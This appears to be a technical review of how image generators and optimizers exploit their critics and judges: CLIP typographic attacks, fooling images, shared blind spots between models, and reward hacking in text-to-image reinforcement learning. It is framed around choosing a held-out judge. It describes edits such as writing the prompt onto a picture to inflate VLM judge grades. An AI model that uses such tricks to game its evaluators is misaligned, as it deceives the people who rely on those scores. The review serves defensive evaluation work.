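Written words can also push a CLIP score past a threshold. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that had to fetch a named object. Its software accepted an object when CLIP's cosine with the name exceeded a threshold. The researchers put stickers with the name elsewhere in the house, which misled the robot in 67.8% of 59 trials. In some of these, it picked up and delivered the wrong object. The researchers selected the 59 trials from a set of 1,199 because they could attribute any failure in them to the sticker,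 so the rate may not apply more widely. The result is still relevant to judges because the robot's test is the same as a judge's, with one caption and one cosine.

Lettering is easy to find. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to locate the words in a picture, then blurred them before giving the picture to CLIP. This worked better than their own method at every model size. It raised ViT-G's accuracy on the mislabelled pictures to 79.6%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by no more than 0.3 points. The furniture company could score each drawing with and without the blur. If the blur lowered the score by a lot, that would mean some of the original score had come from the words.

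## Images optimized from scratch to score well

A design tool can put anything in the picture, and only the critic's score and the limits set by the tool's developers keep the result looking like a chair. Experiments that allow this much freedom often produce fooling images, which a model scores highly for a caption although people see no match. These experiments are closer to the furniture company's situation than experiments with pixel noise or sticky notes, and in a few of them a second model graded the results.

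### Patterns made for one network

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used genetic algorithms to produce images that fool classifiers. These algorithms make random changes to a set of images, keep the ones that score highest for a chosen category, and repeat. The resulting images looked like static or abstract patterns, but the classifiers assigned them to familiar categories with near certainty. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the images on a second classifier, some fooled it too, while others fooled only the classifier used to evolve them.

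*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) optimized images to match a model's internal responses rather than raise a score. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same responses in one layer of a network as a natural image does. Metamers were often unrecognizable to people and to other models, especially when they matched a late layer. If the network ignored only what people ignore, a metamer of a chair photograph would look like a chair to people. The metamers that other models could recognize also tended to be recognizable to people.

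This supports using held-out judges, because much of what one network ignores seems to be specific to that network. However, recognition is an easier test than quality, because a flawed object, such as a chair with one short leg, can still be recognisable.

### Raising a CLIP score without changing the picture

Optimizers can keep images realistic by adjusting a generator's input instead of the pixels. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, turns a list of numbers into a picture, and an optimizer can change those numbers to raise the picture's CLIP score. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, found that the score can still rise without the picture coming to match the text. They started with a picture of a dog and optimized it for "A photo of a cat". The score went up, but the picture still showed the dog, in slightly different colours.

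Liu and colleagues also changed the pixels of a natural photograph directly, using a standard one-step attack. The result looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher score. They conclude that images with spuriously high CLIP scores exist close to any image.

Their solution, AugCLIP, averages the score over many randomly altered copies of the picture:

AugCLIP(x, y) = average over a of cos(a(x), y)

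Here x is the picture, y is the caption, and a is a random alteration (an augmentation) that can change the colours, shift or resize the picture, or blank out part of it. A pixel pattern that works only in one exact position adds little to this average, whereas a cat's ears are still recognisable after a small shift. CLIP's training images varied in similar ways, so the alterations shouldn't make its scores for ordinary content much less accurate.

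When Liu and colleagues optimized AugCLIP from the same starting picture, the dog soon turned into a white cat, and the ordinary CLIP score rose by about as much as before. Optimizing the ordinary score had not produced a similar rise in AugCLIP. A developer who trains on plain CLIP could therefore compute AugCLIP as a check that takes little compute. Both scores come from the same network, though, so AugCLIP isn't an independent judge. It also can't remove an exploit that survives the alterations, and a printed word or a missing chair leg would survive most of them.

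Liu and colleagues also compared several image generators on 30,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. For each image, a model had to pick the true caption from a list with 99 random ones. They ran this test with CLIP and with an older retrieval model that pairs a convolutional network for images with a recurrent network for text.

| Images | Right caption, CLIP | Right caption, older model |
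|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep, optimized on CLIP | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream, optimized on AugCLIP | 96.4% | 65.6% |
| DM-GAN, trained to do well on the older model | 65.5% | 91.9% |

All three methods scored higher than real photographs on CLIP, the model they optimized for, but lower on an older model that was held out. BigSleep shows the largest gap. Its images matched their captions better than real photographs did according to CLIP, but the older model picked the right caption for them less than half as often as it did for photographs. A standard measure of how far a set of images differs from real ones supports the older model's low score for BigSleep. On that measure, where lower is better, BigSleep scored 66.5 and FuseDream 21.2.

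FuseDream did much better on the older model, but augmentation may not be the only reason. FuseDream also starts from the best of 10,000 random inputs and uses a different optimization strategy. The judge in this comparison is very different from CLIP, so the results are weak evidence of how a second CLIP model would have scored the same pictures.

### One image for ten paintings

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would score well for many captions at once. They maximized the lowest of its scores:

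maxₓ minₖ cos(x, cₖ)

where c₁ to cₙ are the captions. Maximizing the average could have produced an image that suits a few captions very well and the rest badly.

Their captions were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. One of OpenAI's larger CLIP models gave the real paintings cosines of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. Freiberger and colleagues then made fooling images in three ways:

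- Starting from random pixels and following the gradients for 1,000 steps gave an image that looks like noise. It scored 0.54 or 0.55 for every title.
- Starting from an ordinary picture, with a budget of 15/255, gave an image that still looks like a picture but has visible flaws. It scored 0.45 to 0.49. Budgets of 10/255 or less gave poor results.
- Searching without gradients, using only CLIP's scores, gave an image that scored 0.32 to 0.38. The search took 18,000 rounds of about 31 images each.

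The last result is the most relevant to a company without access to its critic's internals. The search tried over half a million images, but its result scored only slightly higher than the best-matched paintings, so access to gradients greatly affects how high the score can go.

In a second test, Freiberger and colleagues started from random pixels and optimized a single image for 25 ImageNet categories. It scored higher than all but one of the 1,250 real photographs in those categories (99.92%). It also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 categories, which it was not optimized for. Both results come from the same model, so they show transfer across captions but not to a second model.

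One optimized image can match the titles of ten different paintings better than the paintings themselves do, because of the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings that Liang and colleagues described. The embeddings of real photographs stay in the image region, but optimization can move an image's embedding out of that region and towards the text.

A short calculation gives the limit on how close one image can get to all the captions. If the embeddings of n captions have an average cosine of ρ with one another, then

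minₖ cos(x, cₖ) ≤ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If the embeddings of ten captions were at right angles to one another, ρ would be 0 and no image could score above 0.32 on all ten. A score of 0.54 on all ten requires a ρ of at least 0.21. CLIP's text embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so their cosines with one another are high enough for such an image to exist.

Moving an image towards the text region doesn't raise its score equally for every caption. The gradient-made image scored 0.24 for "Random noise image", which was not a target caption, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for the paintings, but this was still far below 0.54. The images scored nearly as well on untargeted captions related to the targets, such as other kinds of dog, as on the targets themselves. Part of the exploit therefore seems to help with any caption, and part depends on the subject.

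Blurring any 75-by-75-pixel square in a fooling image lowered its scores by 0.1 to 0.2. Blurring affected the scores of real paintings less, and the effect depended on where the blur was. This is further reason to think that scoring altered copies of images would expose many fooling images.

Freiberger and colleagues repeated the attack on BLIP, SigLIP and a large convolutional CLIP model. All three were vulnerable, and the images for BLIP and SigLIP scored well above real photographs. As mentioned earlier, they attacked each model separately, and they did not score images made for one model with another.

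### The same image after a small change to the model

Freiberger and colleagues did run one test that resembles transfer, using two versions of the same CLIP model. Let Δ be the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. To make the second version, they moved every embedding a quarter of the way across the gap:

image embedding: x → x − 0.25Δ

text embedding: y → y + 0.25Δ

This halves the distance between the centres of the two regions. The network's weights stay the same, and the team chose the size of the shift to preserve as much of the model's normal accuracy as possible. The table shows the share of real photographs that each fooling image outscored in its 25 target categories.

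| Method | Made on original, scored by original | Made on original, scored by shifted | Made on shifted, scored by shifted | Made on shifted, scored by original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, from random pixels | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% | 76.64% |
| Gradients, from a picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% | 52.88% |
| Search using scores only | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% | 48.56% |

Suppose the furniture company used the original model as its critic and the shifted one as its judge. The judge would rank the fooling image below almost every real photograph, even though the two models have identical weights. If the company swapped the models, the image would fool the judge more than the critic, because images optimized on the shifted model scored better on the original.

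The shift probably removes one easy exploit. On the original model, an image can score much higher by moving into the text region, where real photographs never go. After the shift, real photographs are closer to their captions, so moving there helps less. The score of an image optimized on the shifted model then depends more on features that match the captions' content, and those features also raise its score on the original model.

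The drop to 3.2% therefore exaggerates how well the shift works as a defence, because it was measured on images made before the change. A generator that continued training against the shifted model would search for new exploits. Another defence had the same problem. Freiberger and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to match noise and fooling images to a special label. Scores for the existing fooling images fell, but a new image optimized on the retrained model scored about as well as real photographs.

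A separate classifier worked better, distinguishing fooling images from ordinary ones with 99.01% accuracy. But its training and test images all came from applying the same method to the same small CLIP model, so it might miss images made in another way.

### Objects optimized on one model and graded by another

Text-to-3D systems are a better test of a held-out judge because their developers want usable objects and need a way to grade them. Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) introduced one such system, Dream Fields, in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*. It builds an object from a caption without using any 3D models or photographs of the object. A small neural network stores the object by giving the colour and density at each point in space. At each step, the system renders the object from a random direction and adjusts the network to raise that view's score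 for the caption.

Jain and colleagues graded the objects by having a different model match a view of each one to the correct caption. They used 153 captions from COCO. The grading view was also from a higher angle, 45° above the horizontal instead of the 30° used in training.

Without further limits, the optimizer filled the scene with half-transparent floating matter that scored well with CLIP but looked wrong to people. These objects were optimized against one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and two models not used in the optimization chose the right caption for them far less often than for real photographs. ViT-B/32, another CLIP model, chose correctly for 31.4% of the objects and 77.1% of the photographs. LiT, which Google trained separately on 3.6 billion captioned images, chose correctly for 10.8% of the objects and 75.2% of the photographs.

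The team then added limits one at a time. Random cropping, a common augmentation, made no clear difference. Requiring most of the scene to be empty didn't help by itself either, because the optimizer spread a thin haze through the scene. When the team also put random patterns behind the object, the object became solid and ViT-B/32's figure rose from 23.7% to 44.1%. Confining the object to a box and redesigning the network brought that figure to 65.4% and LiT's to 38.9%. So how much augmentation helps depends on whether it disrupts the exploit the optimizer is using.

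Jain and colleagues also optimized objects on each of three models and graded them with all three, which measures transfer directly. The table shows how often each judge chose the right caption.

| Optimized on | Judge: CLIP ViT-B/32 | Judge: CLIP ViT-B/16 | Judge: LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (real photographs) | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86.6% | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 59.8% | 93.5% | 35.6% |
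| LiT | 59.5% | 66.7% | 88.9% |

Each model scored the objects optimized for it better than real photographs, but no model did this for another model's objects. The higher camera angle can't explain the difference, because every judge scored the objects from that angle. A company that used only the critic would conclude that its objects were clearer than photographs, and checking them with any of the held-out judges would reveal the error.

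Objects optimized on one of the two CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, scored much lower when judged by LiT than when judged by the other CLIP model, which suggests that a judge trained on different data is a stricter check. But when ViT-B/32 was the judge, objects optimized on ViT-B/16, which shares its training data, scored nearly the same as objects optimized on LiT, so sharing training data did not always lead to higher scores.

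Many of the objects did resemble their captions, so these results partly reflect real success. But the judges' ranking didn't match the researchers' own impressions. The researchers thought LiT produced the most detailed shapes and textures, and that ViT-B/32 produced objects that were too smooth and simple. Yet the ViT-B/32 objects got the best result from any held-out judge, 74.2%.

Jain and colleagues also optimized objects on LiT for up to ten times the usual number of steps and graded them with ViT-B/32 as a held-out judge. The LiT score kept improving, but the judge's accuracy began to fall after 5,000 to 10,000 steps, so they stopped their other runs at 10,000. The extra steps added realistic detail but also strange features such as floating text, which Jain and colleagues connect to typographic attacks. The text appeared even though the system varied the views and backgrounds during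 optimization.

### The same objects without their colours

A year later, Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) showed in *DreamFusion* that a held-out CLIP judge can miss a serious fault. Their own system uses Imagen, a Google image generator, for guidance instead of CLIP. For comparison, they rebuilt Dream Fields with a better 3D representation and optimized it against the CLIP model ViT-B/16.

They then graded the objects twice, once in ordinary colour views and once as plain white shapes under a lamp, with all colour and texture removed. The table gives the share of correct captions.

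| Images | ViT-B/16, colour | ViT-B/32, colour | ViT-B/32, no texture | ViT-L/14, no texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 79.1% | 77.1% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Dream Fields, rebuilt | 99.9% (training critic) | 78.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| DreamFusion | 77.5% | 75.1% | 42.5% | 58.5% |

When the rebuilt Dream Fields objects were shown in colour, the held-out ViT-B/32 matched them to their captions slightly more often than it matched real photographs to theirs. Without texture, the same model was right 1.3% of the time, compared with about 0.7% for guessing among 153 captions. The larger ViT-L/14 did no better. The objects had hardly any recognisable shape, which the colour test did not reveal, and their appearance came almost entirely from their surface colours.

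The original Dream Fields objects, optimized on ViT-B/16, had scored only 59.8% with ViT-B/32. The rise to 78.6% may come from the better 3D representation, but the grading angle may also have contributed. Poole and colleagues graded their own objects from 30°, an angle used in training, and averaged over several directions. They warn that systems optimized on CLIP tend to overfit when a similar CLIP model grades them.

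Replacing the judge couldn't reveal the missing shape because every judge saw the same colour pictures. Let θ be an object and R(θ) its colour picture. If a properly built armchair θ₁ and a shapeless lump θ₂ with an armchair painted on it produce the same picture, then

R(θ₁) = R(θ₂), so J(R(θ₁)) = J(R(θ₂)) for every judge J

No architecture or training data can get around this. Real lumps won't look exactly like armchairs from every side, but the more similar the pictures are, the less information any judge has to tell them apart. Removing the texture changes R, so the two objects no longer look alike. In this case the exploit came more from what the pictures left out than from a weakness in CLIP.

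The plaster-cast test has two weaknesses. CLIP's training data probably has few pictures of untextured shapes, so a low result could partly reflect an unfamiliar kind of image. But the same judges recognised about half of the DreamFusion shapes, so unfamiliarity can't account for a result near chance. The comparison also favours DreamFusion because it rendered some untextured views during its training. DreamFusion's lead shows that better shapes were possible, but it may overstate how much replacing CLIP with Imagen helped.

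Poole and colleagues also tested simpler versions of DreamFusion. The most basic version scored highest on unlit colour views, which show only the surface colours, but it was again the wrong choice. For the prompt "A bulldog is wearing a black pirate hat", it had produced a flat dog with several faces. Telling the system whether each view showed the front, side or back improved the shape, as did varying the lighting and including views without texture.

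Training on the untextured views also created a new fault. The skull and crossbones on the bulldog's hat should have been flat, but the system carved parts of the design into the hat's surface. If the furniture company adds untextured views to its training, it should expect similar faults, such as wood grain cut into the seat. It would also need another way to check the shape, because those views would no longer be held out.

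## Mistakes that separately trained judges have in common

In the DreamFusion tests, the colour pictures hid the lack of shape from the judges. Judges can also miss a visible fault if none of them has learned to respond to it. If neither the training critic C nor the held-out judge J counts legs, a generator can replace a chair leg with a bigger cushion and score higher with both. No exploit has to transfer from C to J, because J would make the same mistake if C had never existed. Defences against pixel attacks, such as slightly blurring or shifting the picture or using a judge with different weights, don't help here because the picture still shows three legs and the judge still doesn't count them.

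A judge can inherit a mistake from a vision encoder that it shares with the critic. If that encoder gives an intact chair and a broken chair the same embedding, the judge can't tell them apart from the embedding. A different encoder might fix this, but judges with separate encoders can also learn the same mistake from similar data. Web captions rarely mention how many legs a chair has, so counting them does little to help an encoder match pictures with captions during training. Another encoder trained this way would probably make the same mistake.

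### Pictures that CLIP can barely tell apart

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a systematic search for such mistakes. The researchers compared pictures using OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions. They kept pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They call these *CLIP-blind pairs* because the two pictures differ visibly but have nearly the same CLIP embedding.

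CLIP may still be able to separate two pictures whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.95. The embeddings can be up to √(2 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.32 apart, so their scores for the same caption could in principle differ by that much. The researchers therefore tested CLIP models directly. They wrote a caption for each picture in a pair and gave a model credit only if it matched both pictures to the right captions. GPT-4 had sorted the differences between the pictures into nine patterns, and the test has 15 pairs for each pattern. The table shows how many pairs each of four models got right.

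| Pattern | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP | DFN ViT-H/14 | EVA02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction something faces | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Presence of a feature | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| State or condition | 3 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Number of things | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Position and relation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Structure | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Written text | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
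| Viewpoint | 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Total out of 135 | 26 | 51 | 53 | 45 |

EVA02 has about 12 times as many parameters as OpenAI's model. The researchers conclude that more data and bigger networks helped only with colour and with state or condition. A furniture company needs a judge that can detect differences in number and structure, and every model in the table got fewer than half of the pairs testing those right.

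OpenAI's CLIP scored low partly because the researchers used it to find the pairs. They didn't choose the pairs to fool SigLIP, yet SigLIP failed on 84 of them. Since Google trained SigLIP separately on its own data, these look like separately learned mistakes. However, the results don't include a comparison with pairs that OpenAI's CLIP separates easily, and SigLIP may fail on many of those too.

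OpenAI's model failed on 109 of the 135 pairs and SigLIP on 84, so both must have failed on at least 58 pairs and at most 84. If the company used OpenAI's model as the critic and SigLIP as the judge, the judge would repeat between 53% and 77% of the critic's mistakes on this test. On handwritten notes, a smaller SigLIP model would have repeated at most 31% of the critic's mistakes. How well this pairing catches mistakes can therefore depend on the kind of mistake.

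### Did the text-generating models inherit CLIP's mistakes?

The same researchers built a question-and-answer test, MMVP, from 150 CLIP-blind pairs. Each pair comes with a question, such as whether a dog is facing left or right, that has a different answer for each picture. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both, so guessing would score 25%. Only GPT-4V, with 38.7%, and Google's Gemini beat guessing. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%.

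Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which means they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right, even if each error fell in a different pair. A model that can't distinguish the two pictures in a pair gives the same answer to both. It gets one right but earns no credit for the pair, so it can score below the guessing rate without being biased toward wrong answers.

The researchers correlated each model's scores on the nine patterns with CLIP's to test whether the models failed where CLIP did. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use a CLIP encoder. The researchers take this as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to models built on it. But the correlations were similar for Bard (0.79) and Gemini (0.72), closed Google systems that may not contain CLIP, so some patterns may simply be hard for every model. The estimates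 are also rough because there are only nine patterns. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5, and −0.45 to 0.81 for GPT-4V, whose correlation was 0.31.

Changing the encoder is a better test of whether a model inherits its mistakes from CLIP. An older LLaVA scored 5.5% on MMVP with CLIP features, 18.7% with a mix of one quarter CLIP and three quarters DINOv2, and 13.4% with DINOv2 alone. It also followed instructions less well as the share of DINOv2 grew. Giving LLaVA-1.5 both sets of features raised its score from 24.7% to 31.3%. The encoder clearly matters, but most of the failures remained, even though MMVP's image pairs were selected to be ones that DINOv2 separates well.

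*Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives a further reason to think that the encoder is only partly responsible for these mistakes. It reports MMVP scores of 26.0% for a model with a CLIP encoder, 26.7% with DINOv2 and 38.3% with SigLIP 2. DINOv2 gave almost no advantage over CLIP, so a distinction can exist in the encoder's embedding without affecting the answer. A new training method raised the CLIP version's score to 37.0%, which suggests that the model hadn't been using all the information CLIP provided.

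### Newer models

*ESC* (2026), a study of ways to make VLMs correct themselves, still uses MMVP as one of its benchmarks. Several teams have retrained CLIP to reduce its blind spots. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) used edited pictures and long captions, while *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) brought CLIP's embeddings closer to DINOv2's. Both report better results on the nine patterns, so the blind spots come at least partly from how CLIP was trained rather than from its architecture.

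With so few pairs, small differences in score mean little. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting the score for any single pattern, because one pair is worth 6.67 percentage points. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* and *Eyes Wide Shut?* report totals of 18.5% and 19.3% for the same OpenAI model, a difference of one pair.

Closed models from 2024 and 2025 also share weaknesses. *MVI-Bench* (2025) compares models' accuracy on ordinary pictures with their accuracy on pictures that contain misleading visual cues. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did worse on the misleading pictures in all six categories. In one category, they scored 80% to 91% on ordinary pictures and 54% to 58% on misleading ones. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, at 62.8% and 62.5% on the misleading pictures. The strongest models of 2026 may well do better.

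### Captions that CLIP can barely tell apart

A judge also has to process the prompt, and CLIP's text encoder misses some differences in meaning. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, a program that finds these failures. MultiMon searches a collection of sentences for pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically but a text-only model embeds far apart. It gives 150 of these pairs to a language model, which describes general types of mistake and then writes new examples of each. *Eyes Wide Shut?* later adapted this method to images.

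With GPT-4, MultiMon found 14 types of mistake, including mistakes with negation, number, spatial relations and the difference between "few" and "many". Without the collected pairs, language models produced only two of the 14, so the list didn't come from general knowledge alone about how such encoders fail.

Tong and colleagues then gave 100 new pairs of prompts to image generators, including three versions of Stable Diffusion. For 80% of the pairs, at least one prompt produced a wrong picture. The rate was about 20% for control pairs, which came from the same process but started with random captions. The two people who checked the pictures didn't know which group each came from.

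Sharing a text encoder between the generator and the judge is a particular risk because the judge may miss mistakes that the encoder helped cause. In one example, the text-to-3D system Shap-E produced eight chairs at a dining table when the prompt asked for four. If a CLIP judge gives "four chairs" and "eight chairs" nearly the same embedding, it will also give that scene nearly the same score for either prompt.

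Some of these mistakes don't seem to depend on CLIP. Tong and colleagues tried 27 of their prompts on DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5 to read prompts, and on DALL-E 3, which uses an undisclosed OpenAI encoder. The failure rates were 70.8% for DeepFloyd and 69.3% for DALL-E 3. However, the prompts came from the paper's figures, which contained striking failures, and the test had no control group. Running MultiMon directly on T5 gave better evidence. It found eight types of mistake, and CLIP makes at least six of them too, despite being trained differently. Replacing CLIP with another text encoder may therefore leave a judge with many of the same problems.

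### Edits that raise a judge's grade

Judges can also reward additions that don't make a picture fit its prompt any better. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 pictures from DALL-E 3. They made many of them from altered prompts so that the pictures would fit the original prompts to varying degrees. People gave the pictures an average score of 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5.

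The team then changed the pictures' brightness or contrast, added a black border, drew boxes around objects, or wrote a keyword, the whole prompt or the phrase "Reference Image" on the picture. They also applied a beauty filter to pictures of people. Eight VLM judges graded the pictures from 0 to 5 before and after each edit. The table shows the average change in points for four of the edits, calculated from the published averages.

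| Judge | Grade before | Prompt written on | Boxes | Brightness | "Reference Image" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.25 | +0.52 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | +0.27 | +0.47 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 2.55 | +0.21 | −0.03 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 1.34 | +0.82 | +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
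| LLaVA-NEXT, 8B | 3.13 | +0.64 | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7B | 3.86 | +0.82 | −0.11 | +0.20 | +0.13 |

Writing the prompt on the picture raised the average grade from all eight judges for all five kinds of picture tested. It also worked when GPT-4.1-mini had to choose between two pictures made for the same prompt. For four of the five kinds, the pictures won no more often than their rivals when unedited, but won more often once the prompt was written on them.

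These gains are best cases. For each judge and each kind of picture, Hwang and colleagues tried up to 16 brightness settings, or five positions for the text, and reported the one that raised the grade most. Such a search will often find a small gain by chance. For GPT-4.1-mini, the best brightness setting for pictures of people made them darker. Chance could explain most of the brightness gains, but the text gains for the LLaVA models are too large for that. The best edit also often differed between judges, so the results don't show that one edited picture would fool them all.

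The boxes allow a fairer comparison, because a researcher drew them by hand without searching for the best version. They raised GPT-4o's average score by 0.52 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.47, but slightly lowered Qwen's and LLaVA-OneVision's. A generator that learned to draw boxes to raise its GPT-4o score would probably not score higher with Qwen. Written prompts are the more dangerous exploit, since they worked on every judge in the test.

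Hwang and colleagues also tried telling the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, either to disregard superficial changes or to reason step by step before grading. Writing the prompt on the picture raised the grade by 5.8% with the ordinary instructions, 5.3% with the warning and 6.0% with the reasoning. Reasoning reduced the effect of a black border from 10.4% to 7.4%, but it changed the effect of boxes from −1.0% to +4.1%, perhaps because the boxes directed the judge's attention to the objects.

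This weakens the case for asking a judge to describe a chair before grading it. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a description helped LLaVA recognise an object despite a misleading label, but that is a different task from grading how well an object fits a prompt. Hwang and colleagues also chose their edits to work against the ordinary instructions, which should have made the alternative instructions look better than they are.

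Training the judge may help a little more. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to judge what is actually in the picture. The model's overall result rose from 0.419 to 0.457 on one set of judging tasks and from 0.543 to 0.554 on another.

### Measuring whether two judges fail together

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. In one group of 37 tasks in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro image generator and OpenAI's gpt-image-2 both passed 20 (54.05%). They could have failed the same 17 tasks or had no failures in common.

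Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong. If their mistakes were independent, their accuracies a₁ and a₂ would lead us to expect

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

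k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means that the models fail together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always fail together.

Suppose people reject 1,000 armchairs, and C and J each wrongly pass 100 of them. Both are 90% accurate, so c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If their mistakes are independent, J passes about 10 of the 100 bad chairs that C passed, and k is 0. If J passes 80 of those 100, c_obs is 0.96 and k is 0.78. This overlap matters more than the rise in agreement from 82% to 96% suggests, because a generator trained on C will produce more and more of the chairs that C wrongly passes, and J would pass 80% of those instead of 10%.

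Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they are different, and it ignores how confident each model is. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities that the models give to each possible answer. Its observed agreement is

c_obs = average over questions of Σᵢ p₁(i) p₂(i)

where p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the two models' probabilities for answer i. The chance agreement uses each model's average probability for the right answer, p̄₁ and p̄₂, and assumes that the rest is spread evenly over the m − 1 wrong answers:

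c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

This version applies when every question has m options. The final step is the same as for k. CAPA and error consistency are identical for a judge that only passes or fails chairs and gives no probabilities. CAPA is more useful for a judge that gives grades.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' written answers without showing them the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Keeping a judge out of training doesn't remove this kind of bias.

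They also compared 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. If the same is true of vision models, a company's new, more capable judge may make fewer mistakes overall than the old one but share more of the remaining mistakes with the company's critic.

That step from language to vision is still a guess, because all of Goel and colleagues' evidence comes from language models. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and their results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities. The formulas work for pictures too, so the company can calculate k for its own critic and judge once people have labelled enough chairs.

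## Generators trained on one critic and scored by others

The most direct test of a held-out judge is to train a generator on one critic and have other models score its pictures. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) calls this cross-reward generalization. If the generator is exploiting flaws in its critic, the other models' scores should fall, or rise only slowly, while the critic's score climbs. Several teams have run this test, and a few also asked people to compare the pictures.

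### Four critics and eight scores

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues, follows the most scores. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator, for about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Separate copies learned from four different critics:

- HPS, here the preference model HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are in the picture
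- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to grade whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and the detector together

During training, the team tracked the scores of all three models and five others. PickScore and Aesthetic Score estimate how much people would like a picture, and DeQA rates its image quality. VQAScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both the match and the quality.

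Training on a critic mainly raised scores within that critic's own family. Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the detector's and ORM's scores. Training on the detector or on ORM raised that critic's own score but lowered HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise under any critic. The combined critic gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated. The HPS run's scores collapsed after about 1,200 steps, so the team plotted only the part before the collapse.

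If the furniture company had trained on HPS and checked with Aesthetic Score, both scores would have risen. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward scores would not have risen, and the detector and ORM scores would have fallen. Training changed the pictures a great deal. Training on HPS made them vivid and oversaturated, while training on the detector or ORM led to plain scenes built around a single object.

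### Broken objects that most judges missed

With every critic, training also produced malformed objects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the usual scores reflect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair shared a prompt, and people had labelled one clean and the other flawed. The last column counts a tie as half a correct answer.

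| Score | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

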